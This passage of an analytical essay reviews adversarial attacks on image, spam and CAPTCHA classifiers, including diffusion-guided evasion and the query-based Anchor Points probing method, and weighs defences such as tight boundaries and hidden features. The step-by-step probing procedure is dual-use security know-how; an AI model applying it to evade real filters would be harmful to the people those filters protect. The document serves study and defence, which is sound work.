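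The victim term $p_{\text{vic}}$ is high when the classifier gives an image the wrong label the attacker wants, because the loss $\ell$ is low for that image. The constant $c$ sets how much this term counts. The closeness term $p_{\text{dis}}$ is high for images close to the original.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p_{\text{adv}}(x) = -c\,\ell(x) + \log p_{\text{dis}}(x) + \text{constant}$$

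This objective has the same structure as Biggio and colleagues', with one term for evasion and one for resemblance, but it uses the logarithm of the density. The logarithm guides the attack better far from the data, where a Gaussian kernel is almost flat but its logarithm gets steeper with distance.

Suppose the original is a photograph of a dog and the attacker wants the label "teapot". The original might have a closeness value of 0.9 and a victim value of 0.001, for a product of 0.0009. A photograph of a teapot might have values of 0.00001 and 0.99, for a product of about 0.00001. A slightly odd picture of the dog might have values of 0.3 and 0.05, for a product of 0.015. If these were the only candidates, the attack would produce the odd picture 94 percent of the time.

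When the closeness term covers only one photograph, few images both satisfy it and fool the classifier. Zhang and colleagues' broader version also allows the same dog in other poses and places, some of which the classifier may misclassify. They tested it on 26 objects with 30 wrong labels each, with full access to a ResNet-50 classifier. The attack produced the chosen label in 97.8 percent of cases, compared with 59.2 percent for the single-photograph version. When the images were given to eight other classifiers, the chosen label was among the top five predictions in at most 11.5 percent of cases.

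In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show that the attacker doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. Their attack repeatedly queries the classifier for its output probabilities while the diffusion model removes noise. With up to 720 queries per image, the strongest basic version reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers from 89.4 to 12.1 percent. Measured by Fréchet distance, the attack images were almost as close to a reference set of photographs (59.6) as the unaltered images were (57.8). The strongest earlier attack in their comparison, which relied on copies of the classifier, reduced accuracy to 17.7 percent and had a distance of 72.0.

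### A generator has its own manifold

An image can be typical of a generator's output and still be improbable under the classifier's training distribution. The images a generator can produce form a manifold that only approximates the one real data lie on, and the generator may have learned from different data than the classifier did. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, note that some GAN-based attacks depend on a generator for one kind of image, such as faces, which limits their use against other classifiers.

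The generator's manifold also has far fewer dimensions than pixel space, so Khine and colleagues argue that it may miss nearby images that would fool the classifier. A successful attack inside a generator doesn't settle the dispute over errors on the true data manifold either, because the generator's images can leave that manifold.

Real photographs cause a further problem, because most of them are not exactly on the generator's manifold. Encoding and then decoding a photograph loses fine texture and can alter what it depicts, even before the attacker changes anything. Khine and colleagues get around this by adding only the difference between two generated images to the original photograph $x_0$:

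$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_s)$$

If the attacker leaves the code unchanged, the two generated images cancel and the photograph doesn't change. The method also allows changes in up to twice as many dimensions as the latent code has. After 5,000 queries, the attack images had an LPIPS distance of less than 0.01 from their originals. But the final image is no longer a direct output of the generator, so the attacker loses the guarantee of plausibility that made the generator attractive.

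### When the attack changes the true class

If an attack turns a picture of a dog into a convincing picture of a teapot, the classifier is correct to label it "teapot". The 3 that became a blend of a 3 and a 7 had already partly changed class in this way. A strong victim term can also change what the image shows. Zhang and colleagues point out that classifiers trained to withstand attacks have learned what their classes look like, so the images they most strongly label "teapot" are images of teapots.

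Chen and colleagues had this problem when they strengthened their attack. One variant also steers each diffusion step towards the classifier's second most likely label. This reduced average accuracy from 12.1 to 6.1 percent but raised the Fréchet distance from 59.6 to 67.4, and they warn that it can introduce features of the competing class. If so, some of the additional answers counted as errors may be correct. Another variant, which slightly changes the text description that guides the diffusion model, increased the distance by at most 0.7 but needed more queries.

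Zhang and colleagues observed a similar trade-off when choosing which images to keep. They drew ten candidates per attack and, among those that did equally well, kept either the one with the lowest probability for the wrong label (the cautious choice) or the one with the highest (the aggressive choice). People scored the cautious choice 0.97 for preserving the original object and the aggressive choice 0.88. The wrong label reached another classifier's top five 11.5 percent of the time with the aggressive choice and 3.9 percent with the cautious one.

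An attacker can run an altered malware file to check whether it still does harm, but only people can judge whether an altered picture's true class has changed, because that class is whatever people see in the picture.

### Do people find the images natural?

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested whether people can recognise attack images that the attacks' inventors had described as natural-looking. They recruited raters online and screened them for colour blindness, understanding of the task and attention. The 346 people who passed the screening each rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one of six attacks, one at a time and in random order. The scale ran from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real".

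Three of the six attacks change an image's colours, and the other three use diffusion models. All six targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifier, and the raters saw only images that had fooled it.

| Attack | Method | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, attack images | Mean rating, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
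| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| cAdv | Colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

Fazlija and colleagues treated two mean ratings as practically equal if they differed by no more than 0.2. The smallest gap was 1.11, for AdvPP, so all six attacks failed the test. Mean ratings don't show what share of the images people recognised as modified, but the mean for every attack was on the "modified" side of the scale.

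The attacks that fooled the classifier more often generally looked less natural. AdvPP, which multiplies a victim term by a closeness term for a single photograph, looked the most natural but succeeded only 8 percent of the time. Adversarial training probably made this trade-off harsher, because an attacker must make larger changes to fool a classifier that withstands small ones. The raters also knew to look for modified images, so someone scrolling past a picture with no reason for suspicion would presumably notice less.

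The raters did not see the originals beside the attack images, so they were judging resemblance to ordinary photographs. Automated scores of this resemblance did not match their ratings. By Fréchet distance, Natural Color Fool was the closest to real photographs and AdvPP the furthest, the reverse of the human ranking. Set size probably explains part of the difference, because estimates of the Fréchet distance tend to be too high for small sets, and AdvPP supplied only about 240 successful images, compared with about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool.

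Set size cannot explain DiffAttack's result. Its images had a neighbourhood density of 6.3 in the features of the DINOv2 network, where real photographs would normally score about 1. Yet people gave the images an average rating of −1.39, and Fazlija and colleagues say many have unrealistically smooth textures.

GPT-4o's image ratings also differed from people's on some attacks. It rated 95 percent of the Natural Color Fool images negatively but only 29 percent of the AdvPP images, which on average it rated as more likely real than modified.

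## How can an attacker who has never seen the training data end up close to it?

An attacker with no legitimate data to copy can still send inputs to a classifier and see which ones it accepts. Suppose a mail filter accepts a message with a feature value of 0.8 and rejects an otherwise identical one with 0.2. The attacker can try 0.5, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Ten probes locate the filter's boundary to within a thousandth. But the attacker learns little about the training data from the boundary's position unless the boundary follows the data closely.

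### The Anchor Points attack

*Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) describes a simple attack that uses the classifier's accept-or-reject answers. The attacker knows which features the classifier uses and the range of each, but not the type of classifier or its training data. The attacker aims to get many inputs accepted, whatever they are.

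The attack has three stages:

1. **Seed.** The attacker finds one input that the classifier accepts, by guessing at random or by using a legitimate example from a similar source. Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018), in *Security Theater*, a shorter account of the attack, suggest emails from the attacker's own inbox.
2. **Explore.** The attacker picks one of the accepted inputs at random, adds random noise to every feature and submits the result. If the classifier accepts it, it joins the collection of accepted inputs, called anchor points.
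3. **Exploit.** The attacker picks two anchor points, adds a little noise to each and takes a random point on the line between them. This stage needs no further answers from the classifier, so the attacker can produce thousands of inputs from a few hundred anchor points.

The noise in the second stage adapts to the answers. For probe number $i$, its standard deviation is

$$R_i = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{a}{i}$$

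where $a$ is the number of probes accepted so far. Sethi and Kantardzic set the two limits at 0.1 and 0.5, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the classifier has accepted six probes by the time of the tenth, the noise is 0.34, but if it has accepted only one, the noise is 0.14. The attacker therefore takes large steps when acceptance is easy and stays near known successes when it is hard.

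Suppose inputs have two features, each between 0 and 1, and the legitimate examples cluster around (0.75, 0.75) and the malicious ones around (0.25, 0.25). A two-class classifier trained on both groups might accept any input whose features add up to more than 1, which covers half of the possible inputs. Starting from (0.6, 0.6), the attacker could reach anchor points such as (0.95, 0.25) and (0.3, 0.9), although no legitimate example looks like either. The attack inputs end up scattered over the accepted half.

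If a one-class model that accepts only a small circle around (0.75, 0.75) replaces the classifier, every anchor point must lie in the circle, and so must every point on a line between two of them. Some attacks still fall outside the circle because of the added noise, but those that succeed are among the legitimate examples. Taking points between anchors also reduces the attacks' variance by a third on average, before noise is added, so they gather nearer the centre of the circle than the anchor points do.

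Choosing points between accepted inputs works less well if the accepted region has gaps. For example, if a filter accepts short replies and long newsletters but rejects medium-length messages, it could reject a point between a reply and a newsletter.

Sethi and Kantardzic tried the attack on ten datasets with 8 to 61 features, using 1,000 probes and 2,000 attack inputs each time. Against a linear classifier, between 93 and 100 percent of the attack inputs got through. On three security datasets, they also attacked models trained through Google's prediction service, whose workings they did not know, and at least 99 percent got through. The lowest success rate was 8 percent, against a decision tree trained on spam data. They explain that this tree relied on a few key features, and that attacks spread evenly over all the features tended to miss them.

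An attacker can achieve such rates even with a poor idea of where the data lie. A second attack in the same study used probes to train a linear copy of the classifier, then tested its inputs on the copy. On network traffic data, the copy labelled only 55 percent of the original examples correctly, yet 93 percent of the attacks based on it succeeded.

### Spread is different from closeness

An attacker who sends the same successful input repeatedly is easy to stop, because the defender can add it to a blacklist. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore also measured how much the successful attack inputs differ from one another. They used three measures:

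- The standard deviation shows how far the inputs lie from their own mean.
- The neighbour distance is the average distance from an input to its five nearest neighbours among the attacks.
- The spanning-tree distance comes from the shortest network of links that joins all the inputs. It is the average length of a link.

Each measure can give similar values for sets of attacks that differ on another measure. Four attacks with a single feature, at 0.70, 0.72, 0.78 and 0.80, are each 0.02 from their nearest neighbour, and the average link in their spanning tree is 0.033. If the upper pair moves to 0.88 and 0.90, the nearest-neighbour distance is still 0.02, but the average link doubles to 0.067. In one of Sethi and Kantardzic's illustrations, two sets of 100 points have almost the same standard deviation, but the neighbour distance is 0.071 for the scattered set and 0.017 for the closely packed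 one.

None of the three measures uses the training data, so they all stay the same if all four attacks move down by 0.6, to between 0.10 and 0.20. But if the legitimate messages lie between 0.70 and 0.80, that shift moves the attacks from the middle of the legitimate data to far outside it.

The results suggest that spread depends mainly on the attack's settings. Against the linear classifiers, the standard deviation of the Anchor Points attacks was between 0.215 and 0.233 on all ten datasets, which include handwritten digits, credit records and network traffic. Inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.289. A large spread can still rule out closeness. If the legitimate data form one cluster with a standard deviation of 0.05 per feature, a set of attacks with a standard deviation of 0.2 can't be mostly inside it.

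Sethi and Kantardzic also simulated a blacklist that blocked any new input within $0.1\sqrt{d}$ of an earlier attack, where $d$ is the number of features. It stopped about 45 percent of the Anchor Points attacks on average. Attacks based on the linear copy were more spread out, and the blacklist stopped none of them on eight of the ten datasets.

### Why a tight boundary admits fewer but closer attacks

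Sethi and colleagues explain the trade-off by extending the earlier example of two yes-or-no features to $N$ features. The legitimate example has the value 1 for every feature and the malicious example has 0 for every feature. The attacker guesses at random. The table compares three rules:

| The classifier accepts an input if | Chance that a random input gets in | Chance that an accepted input copies the legitimate example |
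|---|---|---|
| Every feature is 1 | $1/2^N$ | 1 |
| One particular feature is 1 | $1/2$ | $1/2^{N-1}$ |
| At least one feature is 1 | $(2^N-1)/2^N$ | $1/(2^N-1)$ |

With ten features, the strictest rule accepts only one of the 1,024 possible inputs, an exact copy of the legitimate example. The second rule accepts 512 inputs, only one of which is a copy.

Multiplying the two chances gives $1/2^N$ in every row, so a random attacker produces the same number of copies whichever rule the defender uses. The strict rule only removes the other successes. But an attacker who uses the classifier's answers can concentrate on inputs that worked. After finding the one accepted input, they can send it repeatedly, or send close variants if the features are continuous. A tight boundary can then increase the number of close attacks as well as their share of the successes.

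Biggio and colleagues recommended a tight boundary because it forces attackers to imitate legitimate data more fully. Sethi and colleagues agree that it has this effect, but conclude that a restrictive classifier can be a bad choice for a defender who expects to retrain after an attack. The two groups differ over whether the defender should worry more about the first successful attack or about recovering from it.

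Recovery is hard when attacks land close to legitimate data, because blacklisting them also blocks legitimate inputs. With two features, the blacklist blocks everything within 0.14 of a known attack. Suppose the legitimate examples have a standard deviation of 0.05 per feature and one attack has landed at their centre. Blacklisting that attack would also block about 98 percent of legitimate inputs, while blacklisting an attack at (0.95, 0.25) would block almost none.

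### The experiment with one-class and two-class defenders

Sethi and colleagues tested the trade-off by running the Anchor Points attack against two defenders, a one-class support vector machine fitted to the legitimate examples and a two-class classifier. They used artificial datasets with two and ten features and the CAPTCHA data on mouse movements, and averaged the results over 30 runs. The data-leak score comes from a one-class model fitted to the legitimate training data.

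| Data | Defender | Effective attack rate | Data-leak score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 2 features | One-class | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Artificial, 2 features | Two-class | 0.89 | 0 |
| Artificial, 10 features | One-class | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Artificial, 10 features | Two-class | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| CAPTCHA, 26 features | One-class | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| CAPTCHA, 26 features | Two-class | 0.99 | 0.01 |

On all three datasets, the one-class defender had a lower attack rate (by 0.46 on average) and a higher data-leak score (by 0.49 on average). The fall in the attack rate comes mostly from the artificial data with ten features. On the CAPTCHA data, the one-class defender still let in 88 percent of the attacks, so its boundary can't have been very tight compared with the attacker's steps.

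The low rate of 0.04 may be due as much to the attack's large steps as to the defence. In the artificial data with ten features, about 90 percent of the legitimate examples lie within 0.20 of their centre, or about 0.26 if the researchers rescaled the data to fill the range from 0 to 1. They kept the attack's original settings, in which the smallest exploration step has a standard deviation of 0.1 per feature. With ten features, such a step is typically 0.32 long, so most steps would leave the legitimate cluster even from its centre. An attacker who took smaller steps should succeed more often.

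The resemblance also depends on where the seed comes from. If the defender accepts only that cluster, fewer than one random guess in 100,000 would hit it, so an attacker with a thousand probes would almost certainly need a legitimate example to start from. Sethi and colleagues don't say how they obtained the seeds in this experiment. If they supplied a legitimate example, some of the resemblance came from that example and the rest from the defender's answers.

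### Do the data-leak scores add up?

Sethi and colleagues define data leakage as the number of attack inputs that the measuring model wrongly accepts, but they report it as a fraction without saying whether they divided by all the attacks or only by the successful ones.

In the one-class rows, the measuring model and the defender appear to be identical, judging by their stated settings. If they were, dividing by all attacks would give the effective attack rates of 0.56, 0.04 and 0.88, and dividing by the successful attacks would give 1 in each row. The published scores are 0.67, 0.67 and 0.23, which match neither result.

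If the scores cover all attacks, the measuring model accepted 67 percent of the attacks on the artificial data with ten features, while the defender accepted 4 percent. On the CAPTCHA data, the measuring model accepted 23 percent and the defender accepted 88 percent. Small differences between training samples are unlikely to produce such large gaps in opposite directions.

The two-class defender's scores are also odd. If attacks were spread evenly over the half of the space that this defender accepts, about a tenth would fall in the legitimate cluster when there are two features, but fewer than one in 10,000 when there are ten. The published score instead rises from 0 to 0.1 between two and ten features. A real search doesn't spread attacks evenly, but the increase suggests that the measuring model's region extended well beyond the legitimate cluster when there were ten features.

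What the scores imply about the number of close attacks depends on the missing denominator. This table gives the number of inputs the measuring model would accept out of every 100 attacks sent, under each reading. Under the second, it counts only inputs that also got past the defender:

| Data | Defender | Score covers all attacks | Score covers successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 2 features | One-class | 67 | 38 |
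| Artificial, 2 features | Two-class | 0 | 0 |
| Artificial, 10 features | One-class | 67 | 3 |
| Artificial, 10 features | Two-class | 10 | 10 |
| CAPTCHA | One-class | 23 | 20 |
| CAPTCHA | Two-class | 1 | 1 |

On the artificial data with ten features, the second reading reverses the comparison. The tight defender would let through three close attacks and the looser one ten, although close attacks would make up a larger share of the attacks that get past the tight defender. A defender might well prefer the tight boundary. Sethi and colleagues would answer that a determined attacker can send more attacks, and at a success rate of 4 percent it takes about 2,500 attempts to get 100 through.

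The scores therefore support the claim that a tight boundary makes successful attacks more like legitimate data, but they are weaker evidence of how large the effect is. Adversarial margin density, a measure from the same experiment that doesn't depend on a one-class model, also supports the claim. It is the share of successful attacks on which classifiers trained on different features disagree, and it was 0 for all three one-class defenders and 0.85, 0.28 and 0.14 for the two-class ones.

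Sethi and colleagues left out three datasets, so the comparison covers only data that suited a one-class model. Two of the three remaining datasets are artificial and were generated the same way.

### Related evidence from other classifiers

There is no known independent replication of this experiment, and no known version on current image or language models. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), a follow-up from the same group, applies the idea but doesn't test it independently. Its defender trains two classifiers on separate sets of features and hides the importance of one set from the attacker, so that attacks won't fully overlap the legitimate data.

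Research on biometric login supports the claim that attacks on a loose classifier can succeed far from the data. *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (2020) reports that a classifier accepts a much larger region than the user's own samples occupy, and that accepted random inputs rarely fell where any user's samples lay. Adding artificial noise examples to the training data tightened the boundary and reduced the acceptance of random inputs to almost zero in 6 of 16 combinations of classifier and biometric data. This last result measures how often random inputs were accepted, so it doesn't establish that the few still accepted after tightening were closer to the user's samples.

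*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) comes closer to testing this, using images. It describes a detector that redraws each image from the classifier's internal representation of the predicted class and flags the image if the redrawn version differs too much from the original. The researchers then designed an attack that had to fool the classifier while keeping this difference small. Against a capsule network, which groups its internal units into small bundles, many of the resulting images looked like the class the attacker had chosen, even though the attack could change each pixel only slightly. The added requirement didn't have this effect against ordinary convolutional networks. An extra check may therefore force attacks to resemble legitimate data only if it relies on features that make an image look like its class.

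## What does resemblance reveal about what the attacker knows?

An attacker who has seen the legitimate data can place attacks in the middle of it, but so can one who only probes the classifier, especially if the boundary is tight. To infer anything about the attacker's knowledge, the defender has to consider how likely the same match would have been if the attacker had not seen the data.

### What an attacker can know

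Biggio and Roli divide what an attacker can know into four components: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained model's parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all four. One with limited knowledge typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, but has to collect surrogate data from a similar source and train a copy of the classifier on it. Earlier work by Biggio and colleagues gives recording network traffic as one way to get surrogate data. Its list of what an attacker can know also includes feedback from the classifier.

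Biggio and Roli argue that even attackers who can only send queries know what the classifier is for, and therefore what kind of data its developers used, although some researchers describe these attackers as having no knowledge of the system. For example, anyone who attacks a network that distinguishes animals knows that it was trained on pictures of animals. An attacker also needs a rough idea of which features the classifier uses. Adding code that never runs, for instance, won't affect a malware detector that only analyzes what a program does when it runs.

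Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, give a formal way to compare what attackers know when they attack image classifiers. They represent each piece of information as an oracle that the attacker can consult. Oracle A dominates oracle B if an attacker can efficiently compute B's output from A's. For example, a model's parameters dominate its scores because an attacker with the parameters can compute the scores for any image, and scores dominate labels because an attacker with the scores can work out the label. Fenaux and Kerschbaum separately order information about the model, the data, the training procedure and the defences.

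The ordering for the model separates static information, such as parameters, from information the attacker gets from queries. The query oracles also track how many queries the attacker has left. The ordering for data covers the training data, other samples from the same distribution, and data from elsewhere. None of these dominates another, because the training set and a fresh sample don't include each other. The framework records what attackers can consult, so anything they infer about the data from a tight boundary counts as information about the model.

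Describing attacks this way shows how much the attacker can know about the defender in an attack labeled "black-box". The paper that introduced projected gradient descent, a standard attack, reported three black-box versions, in which the attacker designs inputs on a substitute network and then sends them to the real one. According to Fenaux and Kerschbaum, all three used the defender's training data and training procedure. Most of the recent substitute-network attacks in their survey also used the defender's training procedure, an assumption that was implicit in the papers.

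It is hard to tell from an attack's success rate what information the attacker had. In the survey's results for undefended ImageNet classifiers, an attack that used only labels succeeded 99.5 percent of the time, one that used only scores succeeded 98.5 percent, and attacks that used the parameters did about as well. The comparison is rough because the attacks had different limits on how much they could change an image, but any of them could make an undefended classifier nearly useless.

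### How much does a match prove?

An example from Sethi and colleagues shows how the defender's rule affects what a match can reveal. Each input has three yes-or-no features, and the legitimate example is (1,1,1). The paper defines "adversarial certainty" as the chance that a random input the defender accepts copies the legitimate example. This chance is 1 if the rule requires all three features to be 1, 1/4 if it requires only feature 1 to be 1, and 1/7 if it requires at least one feature to be 1.

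Sethi and colleagues use these figures to judge how well a defender could recover from an attack. The same figures also allow an inference about prior knowledge, though this step goes beyond their paper. Suppose an attacker has got in with (1,1,1). Either the attacker already had the legitimate example and submitted it, or the attacker guessed. The likelihood ratio compares how well the two explanations predict the match:

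$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{success, attacker has the example})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{success, attacker guesses})}$$

The numerator is 1, since an attacker with the example is assumed to submit it. The denominator is the adversarial certainty, so the ratio is 1 for the strictest rule, 4 for the rule that uses feature 1, and 7 for the loosest. Suppose the defender initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the attacker had the example. After a match, that chance stays at 10 percent if the ratio is 1, but rises to 31 percent if it is 4 and 44 percent if it is 7. A close match under the strictest rule is therefore no evidence about whether the attacker had the example, because the rule would have rejected anything else.

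However, guessing is a weak alternative, because a patient attacker can use the classifier's answers. Suppose the attacker varies one feature at a time, sets to 1 every feature that ever changes the classifier's decision, and guesses the rest. The table also includes a rule that accepts an input if most of its features are 1, roughly as an ensemble of models voting on different features would.

| The classifier accepts an input if | Inputs accepted, out of 8 | Ratio compared with guessing | Ratio compared with patient probing |
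|---|---|---|---|
| All three features are 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 1 is 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| At least two features are 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| At least one feature is 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Prolonged probing fully explains a match under three of the four rules. The exception is the rule that uses only feature 1, where no amount of probing reveals the right values of the other two features because they don't affect the answers.

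The defender can learn more by keeping a record of rejected inputs. If an attacker's first input is (1,1,1), the ratio compared with guessing is 8 under every rule, because one random input in eight matches whether or not the classifier accepts it. With ten features, the ratio would be 1,024. A tight filter therefore removes the evidence only from the successful inputs. An attacker can still mislead a defender who relies on the record, for instance by probing from one account and attacking from another.

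Further matches strengthen the evidence only if they are independent. Under the loosest rule, two independent guesses that both get in and both match give a ratio of 49. If an attacker finds one input that works and sends it a thousand times, the repeats add no further evidence.

A poor match is also weak evidence that the attacker lacked the data. In the calculation, attackers who have the legitimate example always use it, but real attackers may not need to. In Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiment, adding a few keywords was usually enough to evade the linear classifier, so an attacker with a full copy of the training set could have ignored most of it.

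With real data, a match is a matter of degree, and nobody can count all the possible inputs. The defender could instead simulate attacks on the same classifier by two attackers, one who has the training data and one who can only probe the classifier. Suppose a one-class model accepts 70 percent of the first attacker's inputs and 67 percent of the second's. Each accepted input then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.04, which is very weak evidence that the attacker had the training data.

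### Adversarial margin density

For real data, Sethi and colleagues estimate the attacker's uncertainty from disagreement between models. They train 50 linear support vector machines on the defender's original training data, giving each a random half of the features. Each attack input that got past the defender then goes to all 50 models. Let $p_L(x)$ be the share that call the input $x$ legitimate and $p_M(x)$ the share that call it malicious. With $S$ as the set of successful attack inputs, the adversarial margin density is

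$$\text{AMD} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|p_L(x)-p_M(x)|\le 0.5\,\big]$$

An input therefore counts towards the total if between 13 and 37 of the 50 models classify it as legitimate. This typically happens when the attacker has some features right and others wrong. In the two-feature example, a model that uses only X1 would classify the attack (1,0) as legitimate, and a model that uses only X2 would classify it as malicious. Both models would classify (1,1) as legitimate. Sethi and colleagues interpret a low margin density as a sign that the attacker has imitated many informative features.

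Agreement between the models is different from closeness to the data. For the one-class defender on the CAPTCHA data, the margin density was 0, but the data-leak score was only 0.23. If both measures indicated closeness, the data-leak score should have been high.

The gap may arise because a linear model classifies everything on one side of a boundary as legitimate, however far it is from any example. Suppose the legitimate data cluster around 0.75 in every feature, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the malicious data cluster around 0.25. An input with the value 1 in every feature is five standard deviations from the legitimate average in each, but all 50 models would classify it as legitimate. The formula would also give 0 if all 50 models classified every successful attack as malicious, because it measures only whether the models agree.

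An attacker can lower the margin density without access to the training data. In Sethi and colleagues' high-confidence version of the Anchor Points attack, the attacker probes the classifier, then trains 50 models on the probes and the classifier's outputs, each using half of the features. The attacker keeps only the probes that at least 45 of the models give the same label, and builds the attack inputs from them.

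In a two-feature example, the defender accepts any input with X1 or X2 above 0.5, which covers three quarters of the square. The filter removes probes with only one high feature. The remaining accepted probes are in the same quarter as the legitimate data, although the defender never required both features to be high.

On real and artificial data, Sethi and colleagues ran both versions of the attack against an ensemble that used all the features:

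| Data | Margin density, all probes | Margin density, high-confidence probes |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 10 features | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| CAPTCHA | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Phishing websites | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.66 | 0.16 |

The filtering also raised the share of attacks that evaded the classifier from between 93 and 99.6 percent to 99.9 percent on every dataset. These gains came entirely from analysing the classifier's answers more carefully, so a low margin density can't show whether an attacker has the training data or has probed patiently and discarded the doubtful results.

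The measure also has no common scale across datasets. The unfiltered attack on the CAPTCHA data and the filtered attack on the phishing data both had a margin density of 0.19. A defender would need to know what each kind of attacker typically scores on a given dataset before drawing any conclusion from that figure.

### Hiding half of the features

As a remedy, Sethi and colleagues keep some informative features out of the deployed model. The attacker can still see and change every feature, but changing one the model doesn't use never affects the classifier's output, so probing makes that feature look unimportant. The three-feature example, where the classifier uses only feature 1, is such a case.

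In one test, researchers removed a random half of the features from the defender's ensemble and reran the high-confidence attack. They also trained a separate model on the removed half to see how many attacks it would accept.

| Data | Training accuracy, all features | Training accuracy, half hidden | Margin density, half hidden | Attacks accepted by the hidden-feature model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
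| Artificial, 10 features | 100% | 100% | 0.17 | 67% |
| CAPTCHA | 100% | 100% | 0.08 | 65% |
| Phishing websites | 93.1% | 89.4% | 0.56 | 47% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 97.1% | 95.1% | 0.65 | 32% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 0.52 | 32% |

The defence did nothing to keep attacks out, since about 99 percent still got past the deployed model. But it raised the margin density on every dataset, most of all on the phishing and digit data. It also lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points on three of the five datasets. On the other two, half the features were enough for perfect training accuracy, which suggests the rest were largely redundant.

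Hidden features also make a match more informative about prior knowledge, a use that Sethi and colleagues don't discuss. On the digits 0 and 8, probing alone got 32 percent of attacks past the hidden-feature model. If an attacker who copied legitimate examples would pass that model nearly every time, each attack that passes has a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favor of prior knowledge. On the artificial data, the ratio would be only about 1.5. Both ratios are modest, and the defender can't simply multiply them across the attacks in a single campaign, because those attacks usually have common origins.

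The CAPTCHA result is less encouraging. The margin density was only 0.08, even though the attacker had learned nothing about half of the features. It was 0.22 on the digits 0 and 8, where the attacker could probe every feature. If margin density tracked knowledge consistently across datasets, it would have been higher for the attacker with less to learn from.

#### Is this security through secrecy?

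The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Sethi and colleagues cite this principle against defences that hide everything about the features and the classifier. Their own defence also depends on keeping something from the attacker. Biggio and Roli classify information hiding in general as "security by obscurity", a defence against attackers who probe.

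Sethi and colleagues reply that the attacker knows features X1 and X2 both exist, and that the defender only misleads the attacker about how much X2 matters. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, the group's follow-up, repeats this reply.

The reply shows that less is secret than in a system with a hidden feature list, but the protection still depends on what remains secret. The choice of hidden features could be treated as the secret key that Kerckhoffs's principle allows, but an attacker who knows the general design doesn't need this key. They can imitate legitimate values on all the features without working out which ones are hidden. The attacker could learn those values from a collection of legitimate emails, but not from probing. The defence is therefore much stronger against someone who only probes than against someone with such surrogate data. The attackers in these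 experiments learned by probing, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against an adaptive attacker who also had legitimate examples.

#### Hidden features over repeated attacks

The follow-up work implements the idea. The defender ranks the features by how well they separate the two classes and assigns them alternately to a prediction model and a detection model. Outsiders see only the prediction model's answers. If the two models start to disagree much more often than they did on the training data, the defender has some inputs labelled by hand to check whether accuracy has fallen, and retrains both models if it has.

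In simulated streams of 20,000 inputs, the attacker probed first, filtered the probes for high confidence, and launched the attack halfway through. A detector that tracked how many inputs fell in the margin of an ordinary ensemble missed the attack on all four datasets, while the comparison with the hidden detection model detected it on all of them. On the phishing data, accuracy over the whole stream was 68.5 percent with the margin detector and 90 to 91 percent with the hidden model, which required labelling 2.5 to 4.2 percent of the inputs.

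Hiding fewer features was nearly as effective. With only 10 percent of the important features hidden, the system still detected the attacks, but it raised false alarms on the phishing and digit data. The follow-up recommends hiding 25 to 50 percent.

When retraining after each attack, the defender can keep the same features hidden or rank and divide the features again. In a test with five successive attacks, dividing them again improved accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average and produced no false alarms. But it can also move previously hidden features into the prediction model, where an attacker can probe them. An attacker who remembers earlier results could eventually learn about every feature. In the three-feature example, if one round exposes feature 1 and the next exposes features 2 and 3, the likelihood ratio compared with patient probing falls from 4 to 1.

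The follow-up acknowledges this danger and advises against dividing the features again unless the old division no longer works. It reports no known documented attack of this kind. The five-attack test doesn't measure the danger, because the simulated attacker began each round by probing the updated model instead of combining information from all the rounds.

### Other explanations of a close match

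Even a match on hidden features doesn't prove that the attacker has seen the defender's training data. Suppose the attacker in the three-feature example has a different legitimate message from the same source, also with the values (1,1,1). The likelihood ratio between having the training example and having this other message is 1 under every rule. To tell the two apart, the defender would need evidence of closeness to individual records.

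Surrogate data is often easy to get. Biggio and Roli point out that developers commonly train on large shared datasets such as ImageNet. If the defender used a public dataset, the attacker may have the exact training data without stealing it. An attacker targeting a spam filter may need only the emails in their own inbox.

An attacker can use a pretrained generator to produce inputs that resemble legitimate training data without collecting any data. Fenaux and Kerschbaum count public pretrained models among the information available to an attacker. A language model can write a plausible invoice because its developers trained it on a great deal of ordinary text, so the person who requests the invoice may know very little about the defender's mail. The defender can test this explanation by asking a similar model for ordinary invoices, with no attempt at evasion. If those score as high for resemblance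 as the attacks, the generator is enough to explain the resemblance.

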